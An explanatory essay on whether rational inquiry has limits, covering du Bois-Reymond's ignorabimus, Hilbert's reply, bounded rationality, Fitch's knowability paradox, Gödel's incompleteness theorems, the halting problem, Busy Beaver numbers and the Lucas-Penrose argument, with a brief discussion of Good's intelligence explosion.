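# Limits of Rational Inquiry: Whether Any Domain Is Out of Reach, and What a Case for One Must Establish

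## What a limit on rational inquiry would be

Rational inquiry means forming and revising beliefs by evidence, argument, calculation and experiment, whether by individuals or communities, using whatever tools they have. Its limits are the truths, problems or domains, if any, that it cannot reach. Many have been proposed, including the origin of consciousness, certain mathematical statements, the far future of chaotic systems and the ultimate ends of human life. Some of these proposals come with a proof, while others rest on little more than a long record of failed attempts to find an answer.

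The claim that science cannot explain how brain activity gives rise to experience could mean several things. It could mean that nobody will ever possess the true theory, or, more weakly, that people could find and confirm the theory and still be baffled by it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for The Conversation, illustrates this second reading with the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives "42" as the answer to the ultimate question and leaves its builders as puzzled as before. The claim could also mean that no single brain could hold the theory, though a thousand specialists could hold it between them, or that the work would take ten thousand years. Evidence for one of these readings can be nearly worthless for another. The confusion people feel when they think about mind and brain supports the claim that the theory would baffle them, but it is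 only very weak evidence that nobody will ever find the theory.

Individual bias is not in itself a limit on rational inquiry. Psychologists have documented at length that people overrate evidence that suits them and misjudge probabilities. But when a gambler thinks that red is "due", someone else can show him the correct calculation. A bias would be a limit only if everyone shared it and no tool, method or critic could correct for it.

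### Four things a claim of a limit must specify

The first step is to specify the inquirer, which could be a lone human brain, or human beings with their notebooks, instruments, computers and universities, or any reasoner that physics permits. A *human-specific* limit holds for human minds but might not for a mind built differently, while a *universal* limit holds for every physically possible reasoner.

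A claim that we can never know about X is also incomplete until the speaker specifies which achievement is out of reach: true belief, proof, explanation, prediction or intuitive grasp. People often have one of these without another. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring cycles without knowing what caused them, and geologists can explain earthquakes but cannot predict the day of the next one.

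The claim must also specify a barrier to inquiry, such as too little memory, a signal that never arrives, or a contradiction in the idea of an answer. Without one, the claim is only that nobody has succeeded so far.

Finally, limits differ in whether more resources would help. A *bounded* limit is set by finite time, memory, effort or data, and it moves when the inquirer gets more of them. A *principled* limit is one that no additional resources of these kinds would remove for the inquirer in question.

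Multiplying two 50-digit numbers shows how much depends on these details. The method children learn at school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, giving 2,500 small products, and then adds up fifty rows to get a result of 99 or 100 digits. Nearly everyone who tries this in their head will fail because, although each step is easy, the half-finished rows pile up faster than memory can hold them. Here the inquirer is an unaided human brain, the achievement is an exact and justified answer, the barrier is memory, and the limit is bounded.

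Pencil and paper remove the memory problem. At two seconds each, the multiplications take a little under an hour and a half, plus time for the additions. But error becomes a new barrier. Someone who slips once in a thousand products has only about an 8% chance of getting all 2,500 right. The remedy is for a second person to do the same sum independently and compare rows, which already makes the pair a very small scientific institution. An ordinary computer does the whole calculation in far less than a thousandth of a second.

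The verdict also depends on which achievement is in question. If the aim were to *see* that this product is the right one, as one sees that two and two make four, neither the paper nor the computer would help much. The person holding the printout has a true belief and good grounds for it, but no intuitive grasp of the number.

Whether a limit is bounded or principled is a separate question from whether it is human or universal. For example, a limit can be both bounded and universal. School arithmetic works even on two numbers with more digits than the observable universe has atoms, and the limit is bounded because more memory would solve the problem. It is also universal, because no reasoner inside that universe could store arbitrary numbers of that length. The philosopher Colin McGinn's idea of cognitive closure, on which human ways of forming concepts cannot extend to certain theories,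 describes a limit that would be principled for human beings but might not be an obstacle to some other kind of mind.

Some limits in physics are harder to classify as bounded or principled. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, distinguishes between what the laws of nature forbid, what they allow but nobody could do in practice, and what is not possible yet. Her example of the second kind is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. By the calculation she cites, a detector the size of Jupiter would not register one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement to the detector would make it collapse into a black hole. If the calculation is right, extra equipment stops helping at some point, so the limit is principled, even though it resembles a bounded limit set by a shortage of equipment. Hossenfelder adds that any such verdict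 is only as good as the physical theory behind it, and that physicists have since proposed other tests of quantum gravity by changing the assumptions. She concludes that nobody can ever be certain of having met a fundamental limit. That seems right, but it would be odd to demand more certainty of claims about limits than of the rest of physics.

### Bounded rationality, walls and swamps

The standard account of bounded limits comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. Economists of his day commonly modelled people as if they knew all their options, could work out the consequences of each and always picked the best. Wheeler (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded rationality*, dates Simon's term for the alternative, "bounded rationality", to 1957. In a 1955 passage quoted in the entry, Simon had already set the task of describing rational behaviour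 that fits the information and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms, including man". Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes account of the chooser's limits "of both knowledge and computational capacity".

On Simon's account, such a chooser *satisfices*. Someone looking for a flat, for example, decides roughly what would be good enough, looks at flats one after another, and takes the first that passes, rather than ranking every flat in the city. If nothing passes for a month, she lowers her standard. This is sensible when looking takes time, and it can be more rational than searching endlessly for the best flat.

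Simon studied choice, and inquiry involves many choices of the same sort: which hypothesis to test, how many samples to collect, when to stop checking a proof. His theory explains why finite inquirers miss things they could in principle have found. It gives no reason to think any particular question is permanently out of reach, since faster computers, bigger budgets or better search methods can loosen all the constraints Simon had in mind. An argument from "human rationality is bounded" to "there are things we can never know" therefore needs a further premise.

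Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, also distinguish between hard and soft limits. A hard limit is like a wall, where inquiry proceeds normally and then stops. A soft limit is like a swamp, where each step is harder than the last but no step is impossible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that each advance in science makes the next more difficult and demands a finer division of labour. They think that if human knowledge has a limit, it will probably be soft, because people keep inventing tools that extend what a mind can do and can combine those tools with one another.

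They also complain that people who argue for limits usually have an isolated brain in mind. No scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided, and none needs to, because scientists rely mostly on mathematical models and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson (a particle whose detection took thousands of people and a very large machine), though the community does. This again raises the question of who the inquirer is, and Boudry and colleagues are surely right that a limit only on unaided brains is not very interesting.

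Gradually increasing difficulty, though, can stop inquiry as completely as a sharp barrier. If the resources needed for each further step grow faster than anyone's ability to supply them, inquiry ends somewhere, even if nobody can identify the point. Hossenfelder describes a worse case, in which people may need to solve some problem to maintain the conditions that make research possible. If they don't solve it in time, they lose the ability to solve it. More time would have removed the barrier, so the limit is bounded by definition, but that doesn't help the people who run out of time.

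### Du Bois-Reymond's "ignorabimus" and Hilbert's reply

The best-known claim of a principled limit dates from 1872, when the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, in *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, told an audience of German scientists that they would never know what matter and force ultimately are, or how consciousness arises from material conditions. His argument about consciousness starts from what he thought was the best possible knowledge of a physical system. He called it "astronomical" knowledge because it would let one calculate the position and motion of every part at any past or future time, as astronomers do for the planets. Given such knowledge of a muscle or a gland, he said, the only question left would be what matter and force are. Given the same knowledge of a brain, one could follow every atom and even say which motions accompany a sweet taste or a toothache, but one would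 find only matter in motion. He argued that because motion produces only further motion, and the mechanical cause passes completely into the mechanical effect, nothing in the account explains why there should be any experience.

Du Bois-Reymond held that even the mind imagined by the French mathematician Laplace, which knows every force and position in nature and can compute the whole future from them, would face the same limit. He therefore did not blame human weakness for it. A being with such powers could assemble a second Caesar, atom by atom, as he stood at the Rubicon. The copy would have Caesar's ambitions and memories, but its maker would still not understand how those atoms could think.

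Du Bois-Reymond's claim of a limit is unusually complete. The inquirer is any reasoner, the achievement is explanation (he grants perfect prediction), the barrier is the gap between motion and feeling, and the limit is principled. The barrier is the weak part, because saying that motion can never account for feeling assumes that feeling is something over and above the motion. Someone who thinks the two are the same thing will not accept that assumption. His main support is that the connection is inconceivable, but this describes what he and his contemporaries could conceive. Near the end, he also weakened his case by conceding that perhaps the two limits are really one, and that whoever understood matter would also understand how it can think. He considered this the simplest hypothesis, but said it was idle to dwell on it and concluded with *ignorabimus*, "we will not know".

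David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his generation, disputed du Bois-Reymond's *ignorabimus* for thirty years. In a lecture in Paris in 1900 he said that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*". On 8 September 1930, in Königsberg, he argued the point before the same scientific society that du Bois-Reymond had addressed. James T. Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, thinks Hilbert probably chose the society for that reason. Shortly afterwards Hilbert read the speech's ending, "We must know, we will know", on the radio.

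Hilbert and du Bois-Reymond disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Hilbert claimed in 1900 that every definite mathematical problem must be open to an exact settlement, and he counted a proof that the problem has no solution as a settlement. A theorem about what mathematicians cannot do would therefore be a success on his terms, at least if it settled the problem. He also admitted that nobody had proved this conviction. Du Bois-Reymond was talking about matter and sensation, so the two men disagreed only when Hilbert added that he thought natural science has no *ignorabimus* either. Hilbert's evidence for that was the scientific achievements since 1872, which show that many hard questions were answered but leave open whether du Bois-Reymond's will be. Hilbert's optimism also met a difficulty within mathematics. Smith notes that on the day before Hilbert's 1930 speech, at another conference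 in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his incompleteness theorems, which ruled out Hilbert's own plan for the foundations of mathematics.

### Good's intelligence explosion, and whose limits matter

Du Bois-Reymond had to borrow an imaginary mind to ask what a reasoner far better than a human could find out. The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected people to build one. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided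 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include when they quote him in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a process in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design still more capable ones, at an accelerating rate. The acceleration is an extra claim, since Good's short argument doesn't establish how quickly each better machine would follow the last.

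How a limit affects this argument depends on whom it applies to. If it applies only to humans, machines may get past it, and people would depend on results they could not reach or perhaps even follow. A universal limit would apply to every generation of machines, but it would slow the process only if designing a better machine required what the limit blocks. For example, an engineer, human or machine, might never need to know why brain activity comes with experience. Bounded limits move as hardware and methods improve, but if progress makes further research harder, each generation of machines also starts with harder problems than the last.

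Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", one person at a time, but whole industries design computers. A machine could far outclass every individual engineer and still fall short of what all of them manage together, so the definition alone does not establish that the first machine could design a better one. Good did not claim to know what the later machines would be like. He wrote that they would all be the work of other ultraintelligent machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

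## Truths that cannot be known

Some statements of the form "p is true, and nobody ever knows that p" are true, and nobody can know them. A few lines of logic establish this limit, and no improvement in the inquirer would remove it, whether the inquirer is a person, a university or one of Good's ultraintelligent machines.

The number of hairs on Emil du Bois-Reymond's head when he began his 1872 lecture was either even or odd. Nobody counted them, the hairs are long gone, and presumably nobody will ever find out which it was. If the number was even, this sentence is true: "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even." But nobody could know that the sentence is true, because anyone who did would know that the number was even. That would make the second half of the sentence false, and nobody can know something false.

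Someone could have counted the hairs on du Bois-Reymond's head by shaving them off after the lecture. A head carries about 100,000 hairs, so at one hair a second the count would have taken about 28 hours.

### The Church–Fitch proof

Write Kp for "someone at some time knows that p", ◇ for "it is possible that", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". The proof makes two assumptions about knowledge:

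- Knowledge implies truth: Kp → p.
- Whoever knows a conjunction knows each part of it: K(p ∧ q) → (Kp ∧ Kq).

It also uses the ordinary rule that whatever logic alone refutes is impossible. The version below follows Jago's *Closure on Knowability* (2010).

1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Suppose someone knows that p is true and that nobody ever knows it.
2. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. She then knows each part.
3. Kp ∧ ¬Kp. What she knows is true, so nobody ever knows that p, although she does. This is a contradiction.
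4. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). The supposition is therefore false.
5. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Steps 1 to 4 relied on no facts about the world, so the supposition is impossible.
6. (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Now assume that every truth is knowable. That covers "p, and nobody ever knows that p", if it is true.
7. ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp). By steps 5 and 6, p is not an unknown truth.
8. p → Kp. If p is true, someone at some time knows it.

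Since p could be any statement, step 8 means that there are no unknown truths, about du Bois-Reymond's hair or anything else. Anyone who finds that absurd must either reject a step or give up the claim that every truth is knowable.

The logician Alonzo Church devised the argument in 1945, in an anonymous referee's report on a paper by Frederic Fitch. Fitch published the argument in 1963. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno recount this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) and date the discovery of the referee's identity to 2005. Fitch apparently saw nothing paradoxical in the result. He needed it to protect a definition of value, on which a thing is valuable to you if there is some truth such that, if you knew it, you would want the thing. In 1976 W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn (the philosopher of cognitive closure) rediscovered the proof and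 took it to refute verificationism, the view that every meaningful statement, and so every truth, is verifiable. Much of the later literature consists of attempts to rescue some version of that view.

### Church's fools

Church himself doubted the second assumption. Salerno (2006), in *Church's Solution to the Knowability Paradox*, quotes his reason, which is that a person who believed a conjunction without believing its parts would be a fool, but "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, consider this a strong objection. They add the philosopher Timothy Williamson's point that distraction or sudden death can stop even a sensible person from drawing an inference.

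Jago replies that the proof needs only the weaker assumption that if someone knows a conjunction, it is possible for both parts to be known, because the fool could always take the extra step. Goodsell and colleagues object that this step is doubtful for the sentence about the hair. If a fool somehow knew that sentence without noticing its first half, then noticing that half would make the second half false.

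Williamson found a better way to avoid the problem. He uses the proposition "p, and nobody ever knows any conjunction that has p as a part". Anyone who knew this would know a conjunction that has p as a part, so it would be false. The argument assumes only that knowledge implies truth and that some p appears in no conjunction anyone knows. That du Bois-Reymond had an even number of hairs is surely such a p, so fools are no longer a problem for the argument.

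Goodsell and colleagues resist even this version, relying on a theory that treats two statements as the same proposition whenever they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. They still reject verificationism, for a reason that holds even if that theory is correct. Let α be a truth that entails every other truth, so that α could hold only in a world exactly like ours. Now take the statement "either α, or nobody ever knows anything and the Sun's mass is exactly x kilograms". It is true because α is. If someone knew it, the second alternative would be false, so α would have to be true. Any situation in which someone knew the statement would therefore match ours in every respect, including who knows what. So if nobody in fact knows the statement, nobody could. There is one such statement for every value of x, and some of them will never be known, so some truths cannot be known.

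Church's other suggestion was to sort knowledge into levels. Nobody can then have first-level knowledge of the sentence about the hair, but second-level knowledge that the number was even is consistent with nobody having first-level knowledge of it. Jago rebuilds the proof inside such a system by adding the premise that someone knows that p exactly when they know that it is true that p. That premise can be disputed, but it is hard to imagine someone who knows that it is raining without knowing that this is true.

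### Restricting the claim

Neil Tennant narrows the principle that truths are knowable. He calls a statement *Cartesian* if no contradiction follows from supposing that someone knows it, and claims only that every Cartesian truth is knowable. "The number was even" is Cartesian, but the longer sentence about the hair is not, so step 6 no longer applies to it.

Critics complain that the only motive for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. That is a little unfair, because Tennant's principle still has plenty of content. It excludes only truths that logic alone makes unknowable, so it still conflicts with du Bois-Reymond, who thought that the truth about consciousness was out of reach because of its subject matter.

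Williamson tried to show that the narrower principle also leads to absurdity. Let p be "there is a fragment of Roman pottery at that spot", and suppose p is true but nobody ever finds out. Let n be the number of books on his desk. In standard logic an "if" statement is true when its "if" part is false, so both of these are true: "p, and if anyone ever knows that p, n is even", and "p, and if anyone ever knows that p, n is odd". If both are knowable, n is even in one possible situation and odd in another. But n names one particular number, say 13, which is odd in every possible situation.

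Tennant replies in *Williamson's woes* that the example contradicts arithmetic. If n is 13, knowing the first statement would require 13 to be even, so the statement was never Cartesian. This reply seems to work, but it oddly implies that someone would have to count the books on a desk to learn whether the principle covers a statement about pottery.

Michael Dummett, who held that only what can be verified is true, restricted this principle to "basic" statements and defined the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts. The sentence about the hair is compound, so the principle does not apply to it. But it also does not apply to "the number was even and it was raining", which a barber could easily have known by counting the hairs and looking out of the window.

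Dummett's principle also runs in both directions, since it makes a basic statement true if and only if someone could know it. Brogaard and Salerno use this against him. Suppose that a basic statement p is true but unknown. Since p is true, someone could know it. If anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, then someone could also know that someone knows that p. If "someone knows that p" is itself basic, it must then be true, which contradicts the assumption that p is unknown. Dummett's account leaves open whether "someone knows that p" is basic. The two-way principle is hard to believe in any case, at least for statements about the number of hairs. If the number had been odd, someone could have known that it was odd, but this does not make it odd.

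*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (Fan, 2026) defends a restriction on different grounds. Propositions are things a thinker can grasp, and a thinker might be able to grasp two of them but not their combination. That may be true of some combinations, but the sentence about the hair is easy to grasp.

Tennant and Dummett do not claim that anyone could know that sentence. They propose their restrictions as what a verificationist should say once some truths have turned out to be unknowable.

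### Knowledge from another situation

Dorothy Edgington distinguishes the situation in which someone knows something from the situation the knowledge is about. In an example from Sten Lindström, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone watching a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows he does, although no player could know both things.

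Edgington's principle is that if p is true in the actual situation, then in some possible situation someone knows that p is true in the actual one. For example, the barber who might have counted the hairs could know that, in the actual situation, where nobody counts them, their number is even and nobody ever knows it.

Williamson asks how the barber could have our situation in mind. When the barber says "actual" he means his own situation, no signal passes from ours to his, and there are countless different situations in which nobody counts the hairs. Edgington (2010), in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth*, answers with sufficient conditions for such knowledge, mainly that the possible knower shares the relevant history with the actual world. The hair example fits this well, because the barber's history and ours can be the same until he picks up the razor, and he can think about what would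 have been true had he gone home instead. It is less clear that every unknown truth has a possible knower whose history branches from ours in this way.

Even if it does, nobody in the actual situation gains the missing knowledge. Fan (2023), in *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths*, notes that Edgington accepts unknowable truths in Fitch's sense. Fan also lists several other senses of "knowable". In one, a truth is knowable if someone can learn what was true before they learned it. A historian who found a barber's tally could know that, until that day, nobody had known the number was even. But the proof concerns truths that nobody *ever* knows, so no later discovery helps.

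### Changing the logic

The last step of the proof depends on the classical rule that two negations cancel. Intuitionists, who tie the truth of a statement to having a proof of it, reject that rule. From step 7 they can derive only p → ¬¬Kp, which says that if p is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an intuitionist can therefore say both that there are no unknown truths and that not every truth is known, without contradiction in intuitionistic logic. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) treats the paradox as a pseudo-problem that arises only from a classical standpoint.

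This position is reasonable for mathematics, where one might well think that truth consists in having a proof, but it is much less convincing for the number of hairs. Even in intuitionistic logic, p → ¬¬Kp implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is false. So if nobody ever knows that the number was even, it was not even, and if nobody ever knows that it was odd, it was not odd. The intuitionist therefore has to deny that both propositions went unknown, merely because a whole number must be even or odd.

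Dummett welcomed such consequences. He proposed reading "not p" as the claim that nobody could, even in principle, be entitled to assert p. Goodsell and colleagues answer that nobody will ever think of most of the rocks deep underground or on distant planets, but nobody can give an example of such a rock, because singling one out involves thinking of it. Dummett's reading would therefore make it plausible that no rock goes forever unthought of. That is plainly false, so his reading of "not" must be wrong.

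### Unknown facts without examples

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a similar point about facts. People can have excellent reasons to think that there are facts nobody will ever know, but they can't cite one, because they would have to know it and then it would not be an example. Rescher called predicates like "is a fact nobody will ever know" "vagrant", meaning that they apply to something but nobody can identify an instance.

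The case for facts that nobody ever knows rests on how many candidates there are. At every second, each of several billion people has an even or an odd number of hairs, and hardly anyone counts. Du Bois-Reymond's hair brings us even closer to an example. If nobody ever finds out whether he had an even or an odd number of hairs at a given second, then one of two sentences is an unknowable truth: "it was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even", or "it was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was odd". People can know that one of them is true, but they cannot know which.

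Williamson sees no paradox here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he calls the proof an "embarrassment" for philosophers who overlooked a simple counterexample to their theories, not an affront to common sense. Others, including Brogaard and Salerno, find it strange that "every truth is knowable" should turn out to be no weaker than "every truth is known". Williamson seems to be right, because the proof preserves the difference between knowable and known for ordinary truths. Someone could have known that the number of hairs was even, though nobody did. The proof shows only that for each unknown truth there is another truth that cannot be known. Philosophers still disagree about whether and where the proof goes wrong, but none of the replies gives anyone a way to know the sentence about the hair.

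The limit is universal, because the proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about brains, memory or time. A knower could escape it only by knowing every truth, as some theists believe God does. The limit is also principled. With more effort, someone might have counted the hairs, but that would have made the sentence false, so nobody would have come to know it.

The proof does not put any subject out of reach. The sentence about the hair poses no hard problem and takes twelve English words, unlike an undecidable question, which is hard because no single procedure answers every question of its kind, or an inexpressible fact, which nobody can put into words. Often p itself is easy to find out, and if someone does, the claim that p is true and nobody ever knows it is false. The proof therefore does not support Du Bois-Reymond. If there is a true theory of how brains give rise to experience, nobody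 can know both that the theory is true and that nobody ever knows it, but this does not stop anyone from discovering it. Nor does the proof refute Hilbert's conviction that every mathematical problem can be settled, because whether anyone ever knows a theorem is not a mathematical question.

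## Questions that cannot be proved, computed or searched in time

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, is a more serious problem for Hilbert. It shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical question open, so long as a computer could check proofs from those axioms. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Hardly anyone disputes these theorems, but people disagree a good deal about what they imply for human minds. Many other questions have answers that a program would find if the universe lasted long enough for it to finish.

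### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, some axioms, and rules for deriving statements from other statements. Peano Arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, states Gödel's theorem for every system S that meets three conditions:

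- A computer program can check whether a string of formulas is a proof in S.
- S includes Peano Arithmetic.
- S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Every such system is incomplete, which means that its language contains a statement that S neither proves nor refutes.

The theorem needs all three conditions. If every truth of arithmetic were an axiom, the system would be complete, but no program could recognise its axioms. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves every statement.

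Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof in a formal system S, which turns "this formula has a proof in S" into a statement about numbers. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G. If S proved G, it could also prove by calculation that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the negation of G. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. To show that S doesn't refute G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. B. Rosser later found a different statement for which consistency is enough.

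S can prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. If S could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Turing's halting problem

A program that counts to ten stops. A program that counts upwards until it reaches the largest whole number runs forever. Imagine a program H that reads the text of any program, together with an input, and always prints the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs forever". Turing's argument shows that H cannot exist:

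1. Suppose that H exists.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own text.
3. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
4. Run D with its own text as the input.
5. If H prints "stops" for this case, D runs forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with all programs down the side and their texts along the top, the diagonal shows what each program does when given its own text. D does the opposite in every case, so it cannot be any program in the table, which contradicts the fact that the table contains all programs.

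Turing worked with an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. A Turing machine can compute anything a real computer can, so the theorem covers every reasoner that a computer could in principle simulate. Calling the limit universal also requires assuming that physics permits no process that can compute more than a Turing machine. Nobody has found such a process, but no theorem rules one out.

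The result extends well beyond whether a program stops. By Rice's theorem, no program can always tell whether a given program will ever print a 7, or whether it has almost any other interesting property of behaviour. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes the theorem in its survey.

Turing's argument also gives a second proof of incompleteness. Suppose that S proves only truths and that, for every program, it proves either that the program stops or that it runs forever. A computer could then solve the halting problem by listing the proofs of S until it found one that settled whether the given program stops. Since no computer can do that, some program runs forever although S cannot prove that it does.

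### The Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a competition based on the halting problem. It compares Turing machines with n states and two symbols, each starting on a tape full of zeros. At each step, a machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before stopping.

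Mathematicians have known for decades that S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, one could compute S(n), the most steps any such machine takes before halting, and run the machine for that many steps. If it were still running, it would never halt. Aaronson (2020) points out in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that any upper bound on S(n) would also work, so no computable function stays above S(n) for every n.

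A five-state machine has a rule for each of ten situations, since it can be in any of five states and read either of two symbols. There are 21 possible rules for each situation, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, such machines. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that stops.

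*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group proved that value. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and many never met. They reduced the 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789 by skipping those that duplicate others. They then wrote programs that each prove that no machine in a large family ever stops. Most of these programs look for a set of situations that contains the starting position, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. None of the programs worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. In 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys used Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof, to complete a proof covering every case.

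So S(5) is known, although S is uncomputable. S(6) looks much harder to determine. It is larger than a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below, whose height is the value of another such tower containing 65,536 twos. No one could run the record-holding machine to its end. There are also six-state machines that people can describe exactly without knowing whether they stop. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Cambridge researchers used an AI system to find and prove rules for eleven of them, but it is still not known whether those eleven stop.

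Small machines can also encode famous problems. One with 25 states searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one, so it runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true. A 744-state machine runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician has now proved the hypothesis with the help of an AI system.

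Some machines run forever, but the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove that they do. These axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added, which makes no difference here. A machine can list every proof in ZF and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does.

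Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this general kind in 2016, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for the fewest states was 432 in August 2025. It fell four times in October 2026, reaching 215 with Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine on 21 October, and was still 215 in early November. ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the first Busy Beaver number whose value it cannot prove is between S(6) and S(215), inclusive. Aaronson conjectures that it comes no later than S(20).

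### What the theorems leave open

A statement that one system cannot prove may be easy to prove in another. With the axiom "ZF is consistent" added, ZF can prove in a few lines that the 215-state machine never stops. But someone who doubted that ZF was consistent would not accept the axiom, and the new system has an unprovable statement of its own. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that never stops, though a much stronger set theory cannot prove this, again assuming that the theory is consistent.

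Hilbert may therefore still be right that mathematicians can settle every mathematical problem somehow. Refuting him would require a problem that no justifiable axiom settles, and nobody has proved that such a problem exists.

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, though it may be hard to find out which. Turing's theorem implies that no single method can determine whether each possible program stops, but it gives no reason to think that any particular program is beyond analysis. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and they can write programs in a restricted style that guarantees it. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results like Turing's rule out complete guarantees of security. This is true for a checker that must judge every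 possible program, but it does not follow for one carefully designed program.

Any system whose proofs a computer can check, and which proves only truths about arithmetic, can settle the value of S(n) for only finitely many n. A reasoner who never goes beyond such a system therefore can't, even in principle, determine any Busy Beaver number past some point. People aren't obviously limited in this way, because they sometimes adopt new axioms. But they need reasons for adopting them, and each new system also settles only finitely many values.

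### Lucas, Penrose and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that people really do escape. Put as simply as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that some computer program produces exactly the arithmetical statements that human mathematicians can establish. The program then amounts to a formal system S.
2. Human mathematical reasoning is consistent, so S is consistent.
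3. By Gödel's theorem, S does not prove its statement G.
4. A mathematician can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that S does not prove, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

If the argument works, no program matches the human mind, and the limits that Gödel and Turing found apply to computers but not to people.

The problem is in step 4. Gödel's argument shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to contain everything that she and her colleagues can establish about arithmetic. If they are equivalent to S, Gödel's second theorem implies that they cannot establish their own consistency. Assuming that they can therefore presupposes that they are not equivalent to S, which is what Lucas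 and Penrose set out to prove.

The history of mathematics also does not support the premise that human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege published his axioms for arithmetic as laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Charlesworth notes that Turing, Gödel and Einstein made mathematical errors in their research.

Lucas replied that people do not behave like an inconsistent system, because when they find a contradiction they withdraw a claim and do not assert that 0 = 1. That is true, but a computer can also withdraw a claim. Penrose restricts his argument to conclusions that mathematicians regard as beyond doubt, which helps only if mathematicians are never wrong about such conclusions.

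The mathematician would also need to know *which* system she is equivalent to. A program that matched her might have billions of lines, and she might read it without recognising it as a description of herself. Then she might not know that its statement G was the one she needed to consider.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This does not show that everyone else has a better kind of mind than Lucas.

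Gödel himself argued more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either no computer program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a true arithmetical statement that the human mind can never establish, or both. He leaned towards the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it.

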